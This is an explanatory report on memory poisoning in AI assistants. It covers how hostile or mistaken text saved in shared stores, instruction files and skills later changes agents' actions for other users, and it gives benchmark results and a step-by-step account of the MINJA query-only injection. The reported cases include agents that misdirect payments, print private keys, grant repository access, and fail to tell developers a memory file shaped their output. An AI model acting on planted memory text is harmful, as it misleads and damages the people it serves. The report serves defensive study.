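# Security risks of text memory in AI systems: whether text stored for one user can change a model's behaviour for others

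## How stored text reaches a language model and can act on it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude combines ordinary software with a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. Many assistants now have persistent memory, meaning the software saves text outside the model and can add it to the model's input in a later session. The saved text may be a transcript, a note about a user's preferences or a file of working instructions. If the model can also use software tools, for instance to send email or edit files, developers call it an agent.

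Persistent memory saves users from repeating background information in every session, but it also gives anyone who can influence the saved text some influence over later sessions. These may be other people's sessions if several people use one assistant or their assistants exchange files. Memory poisoning means causing a system to save false or hostile text that changes its later behaviour. Similar problems can arise by accident, such as when someone leaves a note that is correct only for her own project.

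### Tokens and the context window

Language models process text as tokens, short pieces of text that are often smaller than a word. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens correspond to roughly 75 English words.

The context window is all the text a model can draw on while it generates a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. The limit for Claude models is up to a million tokens, depending on the model, or about 750,000 English words by OpenAI's rule of thumb. Everything in a request counts towards the limit: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), every message so far, attached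 documents, and tool results. According to Anthropic, the input on each turn contains the whole previous conversation plus the new message. An assistant therefore appears to remember the start of a chat because it receives that text again on every turn.

When the session ends, the software stops sending that text, and the model is unchanged. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, describes this as the usual design, in which an agent takes a task, works on it, answers and resets. This simplifies safety, because earlier sessions do not matter if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised.

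Agents still need storage even with a larger context window. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a larger window improves recall within a session but carries nothing over to the next one. Agents that run for weeks will eventually fill any window, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that performance can drop sharply as the text grows, even within the supported length. Developers therefore save selected text outside the window and bring back only part of it.

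### The forms of text memory

The main forms differ in what the system saves and in how the text gets back into the window.

| Form | What the system saves | How it usually returns |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | The conversation as it happened | Whole, or as passages that match a search |
| Extracted facts | Short statements drawn from the conversation | As the closest matches to the new request |
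| Linked notes | Notes with pointers to related notes | By search, and then along the links |
| Graph of relations | Pairs of things and the relation between them, such as a supplier and its bank account | By following relations from a name in the request |
| Instruction file | Standing rules for how to work | In full, at the start of a session |
| Reusable skill | A written procedure for a kind of task | When a similar task comes up |

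Real systems mix these approaches. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source memory systems in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, including Mem0, which extracts facts; A-MEM, which links notes; Graphiti, which builds a graph; and Letta, which keeps its memory in layers. Threader, a simpler system presented in *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), keeps the raw dialogue and only groups it by topic.

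Lin and colleagues note that stored facts and skills can both be plain text, although a system may compile a skill from several past tasks and later load it as a procedure. This difference matters when the text is retrieved, because a false procedure gives the model steps to take, while a false fact has to be relevant to the current question to have an effect. A stored preference can also shape what the model does. Ding and colleagues describe one that silently fixes the default settings of a tool call, so that nobody asks about them again.

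### Text memory compared with learning in the weights

A system could instead store experience in the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns input into output. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this parametric memory. They distinguish it from latent memory, which is held in the model's internal states while it runs, and token-level memory, which is made of separate units that people can inspect from outside. Text memory is token-level, the most common of the three kinds.

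Stored text is easier to clean up after an attack than model weights are. An administrator can open the store, find the false payment rule and delete it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* explains that once an update has spread an experience across the weights, its scope is hard to localise, and expiry, deletion and provenance (the record of who or what a piece of information came from) become much harder to manage. Correcting one fact in the weights can also damage unrelated abilities. Threader's designers chose text because it is easier to inspect and to trace to the conversation it came from.

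Deleting a stored item may leave copies of it in summaries, search indexes and derived lessons, and removing all of these can erase a lot of other memory too. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, a system that records which sources were visible when a model wrote each memory and erases everything that depended on a deleted source. The test used ten conversations, with Qwen2.5-7B (2024) writing the memories. Forgetting 1% of the conversational turns erased 73% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it had worked from four turns at a time.

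The larger drawback of text memory is that outsiders can change it more easily than a model's weights. Changing the weights requires a training process that few outsiders can access, whereas a single sentence in a document the assistant reads may be enough to change its text memory. That sentence later enters the context window, which also contains the assistant's instructions.

### Write, retrieve, act

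Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe an assistant with shared memory by three operations. Let S(t) be everything in the store at step t:

- **Write:** S(t+1) = W(S(t), user, request, answer, action)
- **Retrieve:** z = R(S, user, request)
- **Act:** (answer, action) = f(user, request, z)

W updates the store after an interaction. R selects z, the part of the store that the model receives with the next request. The agent, the function f, turns the request and z into an answer and perhaps an action, such as a payment.

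At a hypothetical company, Alice and Bob share an assistant for paying suppliers. Alice receives a document containing ordinary delivery details and a false claim that a supplier has changed its bank account. She asks the assistant to summarise the document.

In the write step, the assistant summarises the document and updates its memory. This step rarely just copies text. As Hu and colleagues describe it, a memory system extracts whatever may be useful later, then merges duplicates and settles conflicts with older entries. Here the assistant saves a short note that payments to this supplier go to the new account, but leaves out that this came from a document somebody sent to Alice. A claim can therefore seem more certain in memory than it did in the source. In an experiment cited by Lin and colleagues, users supplied a claim in one session, and the agent sometimes recorded it more confidently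 than they had stated it. When the experimenters edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

*Retrieve.* Three weeks later, Bob asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. R searches the store for text related to his request and retrieves the note because it names the supplier. R does not retrieve most of the other stored text. If Bob had asked about holiday dates, R probably would not have retrieved the false rule either.

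The software puts the note and Bob's request into one context window, and the model prepares a payment to the wrong account. Bob never saw the document, so the answer looks to him like company practice.

All three steps have to succeed, so their chances multiply. If, for illustration, each step succeeds half the time once the previous one has succeeded, a planted rule has a one in eight chance of misdirecting the next payment. But the rule only has to be stored once, and the system may then retrieve it and act on it with every new invoice. Over ten invoices, the chance of at least one wrong payment rises to about 47%, if the attempts are independent. An attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted, therefore means little unless we know whether each trial was a single request or a long series.

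The equations also contain a loop, because W takes the assistant's own answer and action as inputs. Bob's misdirected payment can therefore enter the store as a precedent. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the system retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, where later writes create new poisoned entries or poison harmless ones. Propagation makes repair harder. Lin and colleagues cite a study of skills learned over several rounds, in which removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all.

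### Why the model cannot check who wrote what

Chat software labels each part of the context window as coming from the operator, the user, the model or a tool, and developers train models to give these sources different degrees of authority. The labels are themselves part of the sequence the model reads. OpenAI, for example, counts message roles and boundaries among the tokens of a request. A model learns to follow these labels in training, and no separate mechanism enforces them. Standard language models lack a protection available in ordinary database software, which can pass in a customer's name in a way that prevents it from ever running as a command.

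*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. *ASIDE* (2025) explains that an ordinary model represents a token the same way at its input whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data, and proposes a way to change this. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured which role several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025), internally assigned to each stretch of text. It found that how the text was written affected the assigned role more than its label did.

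Models can resist commands planted in the text they read, but their resistance depends on the model and on whether the commands are disguised. Ye and colleagues also planted plain commands in web pages that agents had to summarise. The OpenAI models they tested, all from 2025, complied in at most 2% of 100 attempts, except for gpt-oss-20b, which complied in 26%. A disguised version of the same commands succeeded in 56–70% of attempts across the models.

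Memory makes the labels even less informative. A label records how text arrived, not necessarily who wrote it. When the assistant first read Alice's document, the software could mark it as outside material. When Bob later asks about the invoice, the same claim comes back as one of the assistant's own notes. In MemoryDojo, for example, the software places the retrieved memory directly before the user's request. Unless the store recorded where the text came from, neither the model nor the software around it can tell that the claim came from a stranger.

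Better separation of instructions from data would not fully protect against poisoned memory, because the stored text need not contain an instruction. The note about the supplier's account could simply state the wrong account number, and an assistant that treated the note only as data would still use that number. Lin and colleagues cite work in which plain false assertions got past the screening of stored content.

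### Prompt injection, and what memory adds

Prompt injection attacks use text to override what a model's operator or user intended. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the model. In the indirect form, the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that people had until then assumed that the attacker was also the person prompting the model. That assumption fails for an assistant that reads web pages and email, because strangers can write the text it reads.

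The same researchers gave an early demonstration that an injection can persist in memory. They built a chat application on GPT-4 (2023) with a simple store for notes, and exposed it to an injection that made the model save part of the attack there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. The injection then took effect again, making the model talk like a pirate. Because the demonstration was staged with mock tools, it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work. It also depended on the user asking the model to read its memory, whereas many later systems search their memory automatically before every task.

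Memory can make malicious text affect an agent for longer. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues compare two agents that read an email containing the false statement that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to some address. The agent without memory may leak one invoice, while the agent with memory may save the supposed preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context window.

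Because stored text persists, it can also cause damage after the attacker has gone, and the request that triggers it can be entirely innocent. Lin and colleagues observe that a detector that examines one turn at a time cannot see both the planting of the text and its effect. For Ding and colleagues, this gap also undermines the old argument that a clean prompt is safe, because filtering Bob's request does not affect a rule that is already in the store.

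### Three routes from one person to another

So far Alice and Bob have shared a single store. Text from Alice's session can also reach Bob in two other ways, which require different conditions.

With a **shared store**, an assistant saves notes from all users' sessions in a common memory and retrieves from it for any user. For one user's text to reach another, it must be kept when the assistant writes its notes and then match the later user's request. Yang, Li and colleagues study this arrangement in EHRAgent, an agent that writes code to query hospital records and reuses stored solutions from earlier users.

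**A shared conversation.** The context of an assistant in a team channel includes what everyone has said there. In MURMUR, the framework that Yang, Li and colleagues use for this case, the full history remains visible across users' sessions. The false rule doesn't have to be retrieved by a search, because it is already in the model's context when Bob asks his question. In the equations, the conversation or a summary of it serves as the store.

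**Files passed between private assistants.** Alice and Bob each have an assistant with its own memory. Alice's assistant copies the false account number into a supplier list, Alice sends the list to Bob, and Bob's assistant reads it and may save a note about it. One assistant's output has become the other's input. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the email version in a mock application, where a compromised model looked up the user's contacts and sent them the injection. Giving each person a private memory stops text from spreading through a shared store, but not through files or emails. Switching off the memory feature may not help either. In a study that Lin and colleagues cite, the experimenters gave agents harmful goals and disabled their dedicated memory, and some of the agents still passed the goals on through shared files.

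Each of these routes can carry hostile or honest text. Cross-user poisoning is the hostile case, in which one user's messages to a shared assistant change what it does for another user. In unintentional cross-user contamination, the first user means no harm and the stored text is right for their own case, but it still changes what the assistant does for someone else. Yang, Li and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the assistant that "last year" means the past twelve months. The assistant keeps the definition, and a later user who meant the calendar year gets a wrong answer with no sign of the error. In the payment example, Alice might have arranged a genuine exception for one project, which the assistant then applied to all of Bob's invoices. W, R and f do not depend on anyone's motives, so contamination can happen without any malicious wording for a filter to detect.

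### Changed behaviour and disclosure

Shared memory also creates a separate risk that the assistant will reveal one person's information to another. In MemLeak, a study by Lin and colleagues with synthetic users, a pooled memory returned other users' entries. Dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner, or checking ownership before the text reached the model could each prevent this.

Disclosure depends on whether Bob was entitled to see the text, while changed behaviour, the subject here, depends on what the assistant does with it. The payment rule changes behaviour without disclosing anything improperly. Bob works in accounts and may see every supplier's bank details, so retrieving the note breaches nobody's confidence, but the money still goes to the wrong place. An assistant that mentions Alice's salary to Bob has disclosed something private even if it handles his invoices perfectly.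 If planted text makes the assistant send Bob's data to an outsider, that counts as changed behaviour, and the disclosure is the harm it causes.

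## Experiments on one assistant: whether planted text survives and takes effect later

Most experiments on memory poisoning involve one assistant and one simulated user. The attacker exposes the assistant to the planted text once, usually inside a document or a tool result. The researchers then record what the assistant does in later sessions, after the original document or tool result has left the context window. These tests measure how often the assistant writes the text to memory, retrieves it and acts on it. An attack through a shared memory store needs the same steps, but tests with one user can't show one person's text harming another person.

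### One poisoned tool result, then ordinary tasks

The most detailed results come from MemoryDojo, in which Yang and colleagues compare five memory systems on 155 trajectories. A trajectory is a series of tasks that an agent carries out in order, one per session, in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank or Slack workspace. Of the 155, 93 stay within one of these four domains, 31 mix domains, and the other 31 add a long history of ordinary conversation before the mixed tasks.

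In a typical run, the attacker appends text to one tool result in the first session. The attacker can't directly change anything else, including the user's requests and the memory store. After each session, the memory system processes a record of it, and the next session begins with a fresh context window. The attacker's goals are easy to check, such as a $10 transfer to a particular account or a favourable mention of a particular hotel.

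The benchmark's main measures are:

- Insertion: the share of runs in which the store holds some of the planted text after the first session. A rewritten or partial version counts.
- Retrieval: the share of later tasks for which the system retrieves some of that text.
- Tasks affected: the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.
- Runs affected: the share of runs in which this happens in at least one later task.

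The last two leave out the first session, so the planted text can act only through memory.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) on the 93 single-domain trajectories, in whole percentages. Each cell shows the figure for plain poison first, then the figure for poison that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote over several rounds. Sol received a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs in a separate environment, so the second figure applies to an attacker who knows which memory system the victim uses.

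| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Success once retrieved | Tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 → 98 | 90 → 93 | 23 → 47 | 21 → 44 | 46 → 71 |
| Graphiti | 98 → 100 | 33 → 31 | 23 → 30 | 8 → 9 | 25 → 30 |
| Letta | 99 → 96 | 65 → 72 | 24 → 64 | 15 → 46 | 17 → 51 |
| Mem0 | 61 → 77 | 57 → 72 | 14 → 29 | 8 → 21 | 15 → 40 |
| Memora | 98 → 99 | 86 → 93 | 24 → 32 | 20 → 30 | 39 → 67 |

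The share of tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the success rate once retrieved. A-MEM retrieved plain poison in 89.84% of later tasks, and the attack succeeded in 23.39% of those:

0.8984 × 0.2339 ≈ 0.210

So a single poisoned tool result misdirected about 21% of all later tasks.

The systems rarely failed to store the poison, except for Mem0, which lost the plain poison in about four runs out of ten when it extracted facts. The systems differ much more in retrieval. A-MEM searches notes that can hold much of the original session text. Graphiti also keeps the session text, but its searches return only short statements about how things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the poison word for word, but the statements it returned left it out.

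When the system retrieved plain poison, Luna did what the attacker wanted in only about a quarter of tasks, or a seventh with Mem0. Rewriting the poison helped the attack most after retrieval. With Letta, it raised the success rate after retrieval from 24% to 64%, while the retrieval rate rose by only 7 percentage points.

With Mem0, the rewritten poison made the agent act immediately in 9.7% of runs but affected 21% of later tasks, so a test that stopped after the first session would have underestimated its effect. The reverse also happened when Yang and colleagues tried the same poison on three other models. GPT-5.4 mini (2026) with Mem0 acted on it immediately in 65% of runs but in only 2% of later tasks. With Memora, the same model acted on it in 49% of later tasks, so results for a model with one memory system are a poor guide to how it will behave with another.

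### Why the failures cluster

The average single-domain run has about 7.6 sessions after the first. If each of these tasks had an independent 21% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in an average-length run would be:

1 − (1 − 0.2102)^7.6 ≈ 0.83

Yang and colleagues observed failures in only 45.7% of A-MEM runs. Part of the gap arises because many runs are shorter than average and so have fewer chances to fail. Repeating the calculation with the real run lengths gives about 75%, still far above the observed rate.

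The failures must therefore be concentrated in some of the runs. An affected A-MEM run contained about 3.5 misdirected tasks on average. The concentration was stronger in Letta, where plain poison affected 15.3% of later tasks and 16.7% of runs, or about seven misdirected tasks per affected run. The average run has only 7.6 later tasks, so most Letta runs had either no misdirected tasks or nearly all of their later tasks misdirected.

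One possible explanation is that Letta supplies a small core memory in every session, whatever the request. In one run with rewritten poison, the core memory still held an email instruction from session 1 when session 20 began. A planted rule in core memory can affect any later request, while one stored elsewhere has to be retrieved by a search first.

Propagation may add to the clustering, because an assistant that obeys the poison can create more poisoned entries. About 40% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals included one of these later entries when the poison was plain, and about 63% did when it was rewritten. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries together can make the instruction look like an established requirement. Runs also differ in domain and in the attacker's goal, and the published figures don't show how much each of these factors contributes to the clustering.

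The failure rate is higher than the 21% average in a compromised memory store and lower in the others. An administrator who finds one strange payment should therefore suspect the other payments that the same store has influenced.

### Poison in a well-filled memory

Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which makes attacks easier. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the 31 mixed-domain trajectories after loading the memory with ordinary conversations, about 48 sessions and 500 messages per run. They tried each trajectory with four attack goals, giving 124 runs per memory system. The comparison below assumes that the runs with and without this history used the same planted text, which Yang and colleagues imply but do not state.

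Insertion hardly changed, but the poison now had to compete with much more text for retrieval. A-MEM's retrieval rate fell from 70% to 38%. The share of tasks affected fell from 8.2% to 4.7% for A-MEM, from 8.4% to 5.3% for Memora, from 6.4% to 2.6% for Mem0 and from 2.7% to 1.5% for Graphiti. Letta had been the most vulnerable system on these trajectories, with 14.3% of tasks affected, but with the history in place no tasks were affected in any of the 124 runs. Letta still stored the poison in 96% of those runs but retrieved it for only 8% of later tasks. The existing memories may have influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory.

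A full memory is not a reliable defence, though. Poison still affected at least one later task in 45% of Memora runs and 31% of A-MEM runs. In the mixed-domain runs without the history, poison that reached Letta's core early still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. In the other four systems, its effect faded as more sessions passed. An old store might therefore resist a new attack while poison from its first week continues to affect tasks.

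### Getting text into the store

MemoryDojo's memory systems process every session, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the agent to save anything. In many assistants the model decides what to keep. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four routes into an agent's memory, which they call write channels:

- The agent reads an explicit instruction to remember something and obeys it.
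- The agent follows a standing policy in its system prompt, for example to save relevant information.
- The software condenses a session into a summary, because the context window is full or the session has ended.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

Only the first channel needs a command. In the others it is enough for the planted text to look important, relevant or useful.

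Dash and colleagues attribute the danger to nine structural weaknesses. Two are in the model, which doesn't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of their sources. Two are in the prompts, which set vague rules for saving and tell the model to summarise without regard to source. The other five are in the surrounding software, which saves entries without checking them, mixes all sources in one context window, lets an attacker trigger a summary by supplying long inputs, and accepts new skills without inspection. Some agents also refine their own skills and treat any step that ran without an error as validated, so a harmful step can become more firmly embedded with each refinement.

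Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases. Both agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025). HERMES stored the planted content in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%, averaged over the types of attack. The researchers call this the attack success rate, although at this point the text has only been stored. The gap was widest for false facts that contained no instruction, of which HERMES stored 65% and OpenClaw 8%. HERMES has a looser policy on what to keep, and it condenses its memory when it reaches only 2,200 characters.

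Both agents used the same model, so this difference comes from their design. It is unknown how much the rates would change with another model. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers placed the planted text directly in the prompt, labelled as outside data, so those cases did not test how an agent would fetch it.

The choice of model can matter just as much. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tried to make assistants store fabricated memories about their own users, such as a preference for a certain brand or a wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain server. The attacker controlled only a document that the user shared. One model wrote a reusable attack template and a second criticised its failures, until the template worked with many documents and false memories.

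The tests paired documents with false memories. Of these memories, 500 were about conversation, preferences or beliefs, and 200 were about actions with tools. The researchers reproduced each provider's own memory setup where they could. The table's "stored" columns give the share of planted memories that the model saved using its memory tool, with no defence in place. The "used" columns come from later conversations on a related topic and count only cases where the system had retrieved the memory. All six models are from 2026.

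| Model | Stored: conversation | Stored: action | Used: conversation | Used: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Storage rates depend heavily on the attacker's effort. In a simpler attack, which hid the false memory in a fake user review, the two GPT models stored at most 4.2% of the false memories. The software around the model also affects the rates. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a setup in the style of Claude or Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed comparatively resistant to false memories about actions even in more permissive setups, which the researchers take as a sign that its safety training plays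 a part. Storage rates also fell for every model when a separate memory manager did the saving, with GPT-5.5's rate for conversational memories dropping from 99.8% to 75.0%.

Coding agents seem harder to manipulate at this step. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found in early trials that outside content did not easily get such an agent to rewrite its instruction files and project notes. The researchers did not measure how often such attempts succeeded, and for their main experiments they themselves put the malicious text into the files.

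An attacker may have other ways to change such a file. Gadgil and colleagues point out that developers copy ready-made instruction files from public repositories. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) considers pull requests, which are changes that contributors propose to a project's code. If the project accepts a pull request that changes its memory file, the agent treats the new text as trusted guidance from then on.

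### From stored text to action

To test retrieval, Pulipaka and colleagues put each false memory among ordinary ones and began a new conversation without the original document. The memory manager retrieved the false memory in 90–98% of cases when the user's request was related to it, and in 3–18% when the request was unrelated.

Relatedness also affected whether the assistants used a memory they had retrieved. The table gives the rates for related requests. For unrelated requests, they used a retrieved memory in at most 6% of conversations and 17% of action tasks. With all steps combined, the attack succeeded for related requests in 41–74% of conversations, depending on the model, and in 3–66% of action tasks. Its success rate for unrelated requests never exceeded 5%.

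Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the false memories about actions, so few of those attacks could succeed from start to finish. But once such a memory was in its context, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. It therefore had much less protection against false entries that arrived by another route, such as another user's session in a shared store. Measuring only whether whole attacks succeed would miss this weakness.

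Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks on the public web interfaces, where the false memory was stored in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. They had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so these figures show that the method works on real products, but not how often a new attack would succeed. They report no such test for Gemini.

How a system retrieves memory can matter as much as which model it uses. HERMES loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. In Dash and colleagues' follow-up sessions, HERMES acted on stored planted text in 65% of cases and OpenClaw in 17%. Multiplying the rate at which planted text was stored by the rate at which it was later acted on for each type of attack, then averaging across types, gives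 an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

Gadgil and colleagues tested coding agents with the planted text already in the files. They used Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.7 (2026), and Codex with GPT-5.2 (2025) and GPT-5.5 (2026), and ran each test ten times. One planted rule was to add code that prints the user's private login key. Haiku followed it in eight trials and GPT-5.2 in three, while Opus and GPT-5.5 always refused. A second rule was to use an outdated software package with known security flaws. Haiku installed it every time, Opus nine times and GPT-5.5 eight times. A third rule promoted a credit card, which GPT-5.5 recommended in all ten trials and Opus in none.

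Models that reject an obviously harmful rule may therefore follow one that looks like a normal project requirement. GPT-5.2 never installed the outdated package, but it accepted the rule as genuine, moved it into the file that loads automatically, and left the installation to the user. Each test had only ten trials, so moderate differences mean little. For example, Haiku's rate for the private-key rule was 80% in one set of trials and 60% in another that began in the same way.

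A model can refuse to follow a planted rule but still leave it in the file. In a longer version of the test, Opus did this with the private-key rule in every trial, though it sometimes warned the user about a suspicious rule and offered to delete it. GPT-5.2 deleted the private-key rule in all ten trials and GPT-5.5 in eight. If the rule stays in the file, a weaker model may follow it later, for instance after the user switches to a cheaper model.

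The agent's own work can also carry the problem into later sessions. Haiku followed the private-key rule in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones. By the second session, the project already contained a file with the key-printing code, and Gadgil and colleagues think this made the code seem normal.

Users may not learn that a memory file has influenced the result. Santos de Moura and Güler gave coding agents files that either presented removing security checks as good practice or contained a direct order to remove them. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026), named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, which they ran with two other models, mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning trace, not in the final message that the developer reads. Some agents flagged the file as an attack and still wrote vulnerable code.

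### Facts, preferences and instructions

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares planted instructions with corrupted facts in three kinds of storage, using 1,896 test cases and seven models in a simulated tool environment. The agent reads the planted text in the first interaction. In the second, the user makes a harmless request that may trigger it.

The experiments use three kinds of attack. The first plants an instruction that lies dormant until a later request. The second also plants an instruction, but one the agent can carry out only after asking the user for missing information. The third corrupts a fact that the agent will need later. The table gives the average success rate over the seven models. "Immediate" means the attack had to work within a single request.

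| Attack | Immediate | Session context | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction needing more information | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Planted instructions worked best in skills, where the agent normally finds procedures. Corrupted facts worked best in the session context (the history of an ongoing conversation), where the agent sees the original text without having to save and retrieve it. In one case, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent chose the correct tool but used the attacker's product number. A check that compares the action with the user's request could miss this, because the user did ask for a deletion.

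Some agents even collected the details an attack needed. In one simulated case, a skill for finding locations contained a planted note about a private code repository. When the user asked for nearby coffee shops, the agent asked for the repository's ID and a collaborator's name, gave that person access, and then listed the coffee shops.

Results varied widely around the averages. With dormant instructions in skills, the attack succeeded in 93% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.5% for Qwen3.5-Flash (both 2026). Li and colleagues excluded candidate tasks that could not be completed even when the user directly asked for the harmful action, so the rates cover only feasible attacks. In a smaller test in OpenCode, with working file, database and web tools, the overall success rate was about 40% for each of two models.

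An attack that fails at first may still succeed later. Li and colleagues took cases in which Qwen3.5-Plus (2026) had saved the planted text but the attack had failed, and gave the agent one more opportunity in a new session. The total success rate among saved cases rose from 41% to 86% for dormant instructions in memory and from 61% to 94% for corrupted facts. When they put more interactions between planting and trigger, up to 20 in all, the success rate of corrupted facts fell from 63% to 41% in the session context and from 69% to 63% in skills.

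Models sometimes correct planted false facts. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) planted several kinds of text and checked whether a model still followed them ten turns later. With Llama-3.1-8B (2024), planted preferences and instructions still worked in all ten trials. An adopted persona faded from 90% to 10%, and the model corrected the false facts every time. GPT-4o-mini (2024) also corrected them, but two versions of Qwen2.5-coder (2024) kept repeating them, so Wang does not claim that models generally correct false facts.

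These results are weaker evidence than those from the larger benchmarks. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and Wang has withdrawn several significance tests from other parts of the paper. Wang also introduced the planted text through system prompts, tool registrations and response rules, so it did not have to survive a memory system's summarising.

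Wang's finding is compatible with the high success of corrupted facts in Li and colleagues' tests. One of Wang's false facts apparently concerned the capital of France, which a model learns in training. Training doesn't cover private facts such as a shop's product numbers or a supplier's bank account. The memory store may be the model's only source for these, so self-correction offers little protection.

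### What carries over to a second user

None of these experiments shows one person's text affecting what another person's assistant does. In MemoryDojo, *Hidden in Memory* and *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, the same simulated user makes the earlier and later requests. The files in *Bad Memory* belong to one fictional software engineer. Dash and colleagues exclude memory shared by several users. Wang measures spread between agents, with contamination rising from 40% to 75% along a chain of four, but these agents are stages of one automated process. Santos de Moura and Güler study the closest case, in which one contributor can influence another developer's agent through a pull request. Their experiment tests the effect of the altered file, but not whether it passes from one person to the other.

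The results are still relevant to shared memory. If a store does not distinguish between users, the system handles Bob's request as it would another request from Alice. The risk then depends on how similar their work is. In MemoryDojo's mixed-domain runs, poison in A-MEM affected 22% of later tasks in the domain it targeted and 3.5% of tasks elsewhere. Pulipaka and colleagues found an even larger difference between related and unrelated requests. Two colleagues who pay the same suppliers should therefore be at greater risk from each other's stored text than two strangers who use the same assistant.

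Some conditions would change if a second user shared the memory. A false memory about Alice's preferences may carry her name, which gives the model a reason to ignore it when Bob asks. A rule about a supplier isn't tied to one user, so it lacks that limit. A store with many users also fills up faster, and a fuller store weakened new poison in MemoryDojo, but more people would also make requests that could retrieve the poison. Experiments with one user can't show which of these effects is stronger.

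## Experiments with a hostile user of a shared assistant

An attacker with an account on a shared assistant can type to it like any other user, without having to hide text in a document and wait for someone to open it. Whatever the system keeps from that session can reach everyone else. Researchers have tested this with a shared store of past work and with a team conversation in which the assistant reads every message.

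### Planting false examples by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, attacked agents that reuse past work from a store shared by all users. After answering a question, such an agent saves the question together with its reasoning. When a new question q arrives, the software finds the k most similar saved questions and puts them before the model as worked examples:

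(q₁, s₁), (q₂, s₂), …, (qₖ, sₖ), q

Here s₁ is the saved reasoning for question q₁, and so on. The model tends to follow the reasoning in the examples when it answers q. Each record contains a question and its reasoning, but not who asked it.

The attack, called MINJA, assumes an attacker who cannot edit the store or touch anyone else's questions. Suppose the agent answers questions about hospital records, and the attacker wants anyone who asks about patient A to receive patient B's data. An ordinary question about A would only add a correct record. The attacker therefore works in stages:

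1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation of why A's data is now under B's number. The agent begins its reasoning with this claim and looks up B, and the software saves the question and the reasoning.
2. The attacker asks again with a shorter explanation. The search returns the earlier record as an example, which makes up for the missing words, and the agent looks up B again.
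3. The attacker keeps shortening until none of the explanation remains. The store now contains a plain question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B.

A nurse who later asks about A will probably type something close to that plain question. The search then retrieves the false records, and the agent follows the reasoning in them. The attacker can't know exactly what the nurse will ask, so the false claim is general enough to fit any question about A.

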